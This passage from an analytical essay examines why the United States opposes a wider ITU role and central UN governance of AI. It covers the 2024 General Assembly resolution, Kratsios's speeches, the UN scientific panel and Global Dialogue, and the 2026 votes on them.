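After the 2022 election, a commentator named Frieden told Communications Daily that he hoped the ITU would "stick to its knitting", meaning standards, spectrum and development (*American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*, 2022). Few people would object to that list, but it excludes little of the ITU's AI work, because the ITU can describe most of that work as either standards or development.

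The United States prefers a narrow mandate for the ITU partly because of how the ITU makes decisions. Each state has one vote, so a government with no AI industry has as much voting power as the United States. Writing about the internet, Komaitis and Sherman asked readers to imagine 193 states negotiating a standard on privacy or security, and thought the ITU too slow and formal for such technical work. AI changes at least as fast as the internet. The objection is strongest for disputed subjects, because uncontested technical texts can pass without a vote by states. SC 42 also uses equal voting.

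Duplication is a more practical worry. If two organisations write standards on the same subject, companies have to follow both and may face conflicting requirements. This is hardest on small firms and poor countries. The Council of the EU shares this concern and, in its *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), asked the ITU to focus on its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies. But the Council also supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI, so it evidently did not think avoiding duplication required a ban.

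The ITU tries to limit overlap by working with ISO and IEC. The three share a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, and they jointly developed an AI system for compressing images. The database helps people notice duplication, but it can't stop an ITU study group from starting a project that SC 42 already has.

American officials and their allies also fear that authoritarian governments will use the ITU to spread technology for surveillance and control. The best-documented case is New IP, Huawei's plan for new internet protocols. A person who attended the company's presentation told the German Marshall Fund that the design included a central point that could cut off communication with a particular address. An AI equivalent might be a standard for cameras that identify people in a crowd, which a government could defend as UN-approved.

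New IP is evidence for both sides. Its rejection in 2020 shows that the ITU's procedures can stop such a proposal. But according to Komaitis and Sherman, China renamed the plan "IPv6+", and it moved to a study group that deals with the environment. Opponents therefore have to keep attending meetings, even in groups where they might not expect the subject to come up. This is a good reason for the United States to send more engineers to the ITU. It is a somewhat weaker reason to narrow the ITU's mandate, since New IP was about networks, which almost any mandate for the ITU would cover.

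Supporters of a wider mandate can point to the ITU's membership. Every member state has a seat, including the poorer countries that NIST's respondents said were missing from other standards bodies, and 179 of the 194 attended the conference in Doha. Komaitis and Sherman, who oppose a larger ITU role in the internet, acknowledge that African governments have felt excluded from decisions about it and see the ITU as one of the few places where they have power. But a seat doesn't guarantee influence, and after the 2026 elections none of the ITU's five top officials comes from Africa.

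The ITU's training is meant to help countries that lack experts to send. In 2025 a Japanese-funded project taught 253 people from 16 countries in Asia and the Pacific about AI technology and standards. The number is small, but NIST's own plan recommended this kind of help. A narrow mandate would not have to end such training, since the American and Canadian draft of 2022 called for the ITU to build members' capacity, within limits.

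The disagreement is about training and advice on AI law and ethics. The United States could correctly say that the OECD and UNESCO already offer guidance, and it could argue that ITU staff are experts in networks, not regulation. But a ministry with two or three officials working on AI may still find it useful to have a course from an organisation its country already belongs to. The course binds nobody and gives no state a vote over American companies, so the arguments about voting and state-backed technology have little force against it. Duplication alone seems a weak reason to prohibit it. To justify a prohibition, the United States needs to argue that UN bodies should stay out of AI governance altogether.

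## Why the United States rejects central UN governance of AI

In March 2024 the United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Morning Star notes that China was a co-sponsor. The Assembly asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and urged governments and companies to develop ways to regulate and govern AI. The resolution also stressed "the urgency of achieving global consensus" on safe AI, as quoted in the Jersey Evening Post.

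General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so the resolution was not binding. But the United States was treating the UN as a proper place to discuss how states should govern AI. Eighteen months later, it told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI.

### From the 2024 resolution to the AI Action Plan

This broke with the approach of the first Trump administration as well as Biden's. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, where the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).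 The first clear sign of change came in early 2025, when the new administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. One of the plan's policy actions was to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House told officials to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation, which requires the United States to keep taking part in them.

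American diplomats were still fairly accommodating a month later. On 26 August the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI text but didn't. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

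### Exporting American AI

The policy is also commercial. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export "full-stack" AI packages, which combine components such as chips, data centres, models and applications. According to CSIS, the programme is meant to get other countries to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. If enough countries build on the same American systems, those systems become a de facto standard, one that people follow because it is already in use rather than because a committee agreed on it.

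Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, promoted the plan at a ministerial meeting in South Korea two weeks after its release. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) said the aim was for America to be the "global partner of choice". By February 2026 the government had put substantial public money behind the plan. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) announced AI programmes at several federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, to help poorer countries pay for American systems. The Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and a National Champions Initiative would integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack.

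It is hard to call this "private-sector-led" in the usual American sense. Companies design the products, but the government lends money for them, advertises them and sends people to install them. Customers also lack the say that members of a voluntary consensus body would have. A ministry in Kenya that buys an American system can customise it, but has no vote on how the next version works.

Kratsios said that American companies win "on the merits" and that the government does not want to impose global standards or lock customers in. Some buyers will certainly choose American AI because it is better, but a buyer who chooses it because of a cheap loan has not judged it on merit alone. The government could reasonably defend the loans by replying that China also supports its exporters, but that defence makes the programme look more like industrial policy than standards policy. One item in the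 New Delhi speech, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, does fit the older approach.

### Kratsios in New York and New Delhi

Kratsios told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that get in the way of progress. He said a better future would come from free citizens, independent nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen".

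Kratsios put the position more broadly in New Delhi five months later, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He mentioned centralised control in a separate sentence, so the rejection seemed to cover looser arrangements as well. He said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He warned other countries against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

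He supported some regulation. In the same speech he said people would not trust AI without policies to protect the public interest, and that the administration wanted national legislation covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He preferred rules for particular uses and sectors, adapted from existing ones.

### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue can do

The two UN bodies the United States objects to are weak. Both go back to a September 2024 report in which a UN advisory group called for a scientific panel on AI similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation. According to Minkara, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their job is to write an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects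 of AI, and they cannot inspect companies or set standards.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and others, starting at the ITU's 2026 AI for Good summit in Geneva. Its subjects include safety, the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries, and how to make national rules compatible, but not military uses. It can help states reach a consensus but can't make them act on it. The US government stayed away from the launch in New York in September 2025, while Microsoft and Meta took part.

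On 12 February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). About 70 states did not vote. The American representative called both the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

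The United States also complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, as the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Secretary-General António Guterres said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. This does not explain why the reviewers preferred one candidate to another, so the complaint may have some merit. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, had also asked for transparent selection but welcomed the list. Britain wanted the members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. A better selection process would not have satisfied the United States, since it thought the whole subject was outside the UN's competence.

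President Trump repeated this position at the General Assembly in September 2026, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and comparing warnings about its dangers to a hoax (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Most governments seem to be moving the other way. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in that year's debate, up from five four years earlier, and many treated it as a question of governance. Two months later, the United States proposed that the ITU stop all its work on AI governance.

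### The November 2026 vote on Russia's draft

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee voted on a Russian draft about AI and development. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. According to *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the draft also stated that AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies.

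The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik gives 42. The higher figure is probably right, which would mean that 183 states took part and fewer than half of them supported the draft. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

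States gave different reasons for opposing the draft, so the 57 votes do not show support for the American position. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft broke an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural, and Britain complained about the lack of consensus. Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted no.

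Many of the same states support the bodies that the United States rejects. The EU welcomed the panel in February, along with Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Norway, and was looking forward to its first report in June (European Union's *EU Statement* (2026)). The February vote is therefore a much better measure of support for the American view of the panel, which only Paraguay shared.

The American vote in November may also be weaker evidence of US views on AI than it appears. The United States opposed several other development texts in the same committee that week, including one on sand and dust storms that passed by 179 votes to 3.

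### Is the UN trying to control AI?

The American argument depends first on the claim that international bodies want central control. One objection is that the panel and the Dialogue have no power to control anything. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied similarly in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that regulation stays with sovereign states. The law also protects the United States, because treaties bind only the states that join them and the United States can veto any binding decision of the Security Council.

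The United States can reply that many governments want more than a discussion. At the meeting where Kratsios spoke, Pakistan's defence minister said AI governance must be "anchored in the legitimacy of the United Nations system". Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies. France called for a "common governance architecture". The advisory group that proposed the Dialogue expected it to work towards a multilateral framework. UN mandates can also expand, as the ITU's work on AI has.

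A UN text on AI governance could affect American companies even if the US government did not agree to it. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad. If their governments copied the text into national law, the companies would have to comply with it in those countries.

"Centralized control" is a poor description of an annual report and an annual meeting, though the worry about where they could lead is reasonable. The United States could take part in both and still refuse any binding proposal.

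### Would UN governance slow innovation?

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. He also argued that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies from competition and keep poor countries out of the AI economy. The first effect is plausible, because a large company can afford more lawyers than a start-up. The UN's pace is also a problem, as many of its procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and AI changes faster than diplomats can agree, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

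This is a good argument against detailed UN rules for AI. But no such rules exist, so there is no evidence that they have slowed anything, and a panel that summarises research places very little burden on developers.

Some international coordination might help companies. Kratsios himself said that uncertainty about regulation holds back adoption in the United States. If each country sets its own rules, a company that sells in 100 countries may have to follow 100 sets of them. Guterres listed "reducing barriers" between national rules among the goals of the Dialogue.

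The United States would presumably reply that private standards bodies can handle differences between countries' AI rules without the UN. If regulators in different countries accept the same test method, a company can run the test once and use the result everywhere. This is the most direct way the preference for private-sector-led standards supports rejecting UN governance. But shared tests resolve only technical differences. Two governments can use the same test for facial recognition and still disagree about whether the police should be allowed to use it.

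### Would China steer it?

Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, said in February 2026 that America would not hand authority over AI to bodies open to influence from "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies". China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, as it told the Security Council in September 2025. It had published its own global AI plan three days after the American one. CSIS thinks China sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence among developing countries. Russia told the Council that states should play "the leading role" in any agreement, which is close to the kind of system the United States fears.

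The panel's membership gives only limited support to this concern. Two of its 40 members are Chinese and two are American. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, and similar doubts could arise about others. Still, a few members with government ties would struggle to control a report by 40 people.

The best objection to the US position is that American absence makes Chinese influence more likely. CSIS describes a "leadership vacuum" that China appears ready to fill. At their first meeting, the panel's members had to decide how to choose topics and settle disputes. China had already asked them to make help for developing countries a "core issue". The United States has less chance to shape such decisions if it stays outside.

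The United States might answer that taking part gives these bodies a legitimacy they would otherwise lack. CSIS also lends this some support, since it thinks the American rejection makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term. The United States has not lost much if China comes to lead a forum that achieves little, but the forum may become more important. America's allies have remained in it, and ministries with few specialists of their own may well rely on the report that 40 experts will produce every year.

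American policy in the ITU also counts against staying away from the Dialogue. The United States campaigned for the ITU's top post, won it twice and sent detailed proposals. It may put more effort into the ITU because that body deals with radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, which American companies need, while the Dialogue offers them less. But that doesn't show that absence is the best way to limit China's influence elsewhere.

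### Should governance be national?

Kratsios's claim that AI governance should be local has wide appeal. Countries differ in their laws, languages and priorities, and a hospital in India may need different rules from one in Norway. Many developing countries also emphasised sovereignty when the UN created the panel and the Dialogue, but they drew a different conclusion from it than Kratsios did. Somalia's president warned the Security Council about "digital colonialism" and dependence on foreign technology. A small country may think a seat in a UN meeting protects its independence better than a contract with an American supplier.

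Kratsios answered that customers would own what they bought ("They build it; it's yours") and could keep sensitive data within their borders. That would reduce some kinds of dependence, but it would not give customers control over future chips or export rules, which the US government can change.

Cross-border risks are a harder problem for the American view. One country's rules offer little protection if a model developed elsewhere helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Spain's representative argued in February 2026 that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Axios (2025) warned that the United States might be outside any global agreement on handling an AI disaster.

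Some people in the American AI industry also want more international cooperation. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They signed as individuals and did not ask for UN control. But the administration relies on industry's expertise when it argues for private-sector-led standards, so it can't easily dismiss that expertise when industry employees ask for international action.

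Trump's reply is that such fears are exaggerated and that the government should encourage AI, "not rein it in". But the government does treat some serious risks as real, since NIST coordinates tests for them. It could also argue that "like-minded nations" can cooperate without the UN. That is probably faster than negotiating with every UN member, and it may be enough for sharing test methods or warnings. But such a group would leave out China, and a limit on dangerous systems would not work well unless Chinese developers also followed it. A direct agreement between Washington and Beijing could fill that gap without any UN body. Kratsios's phrase about the cooperation of statesmen is consistent with such an agreement, though he did not propose one in either speech.
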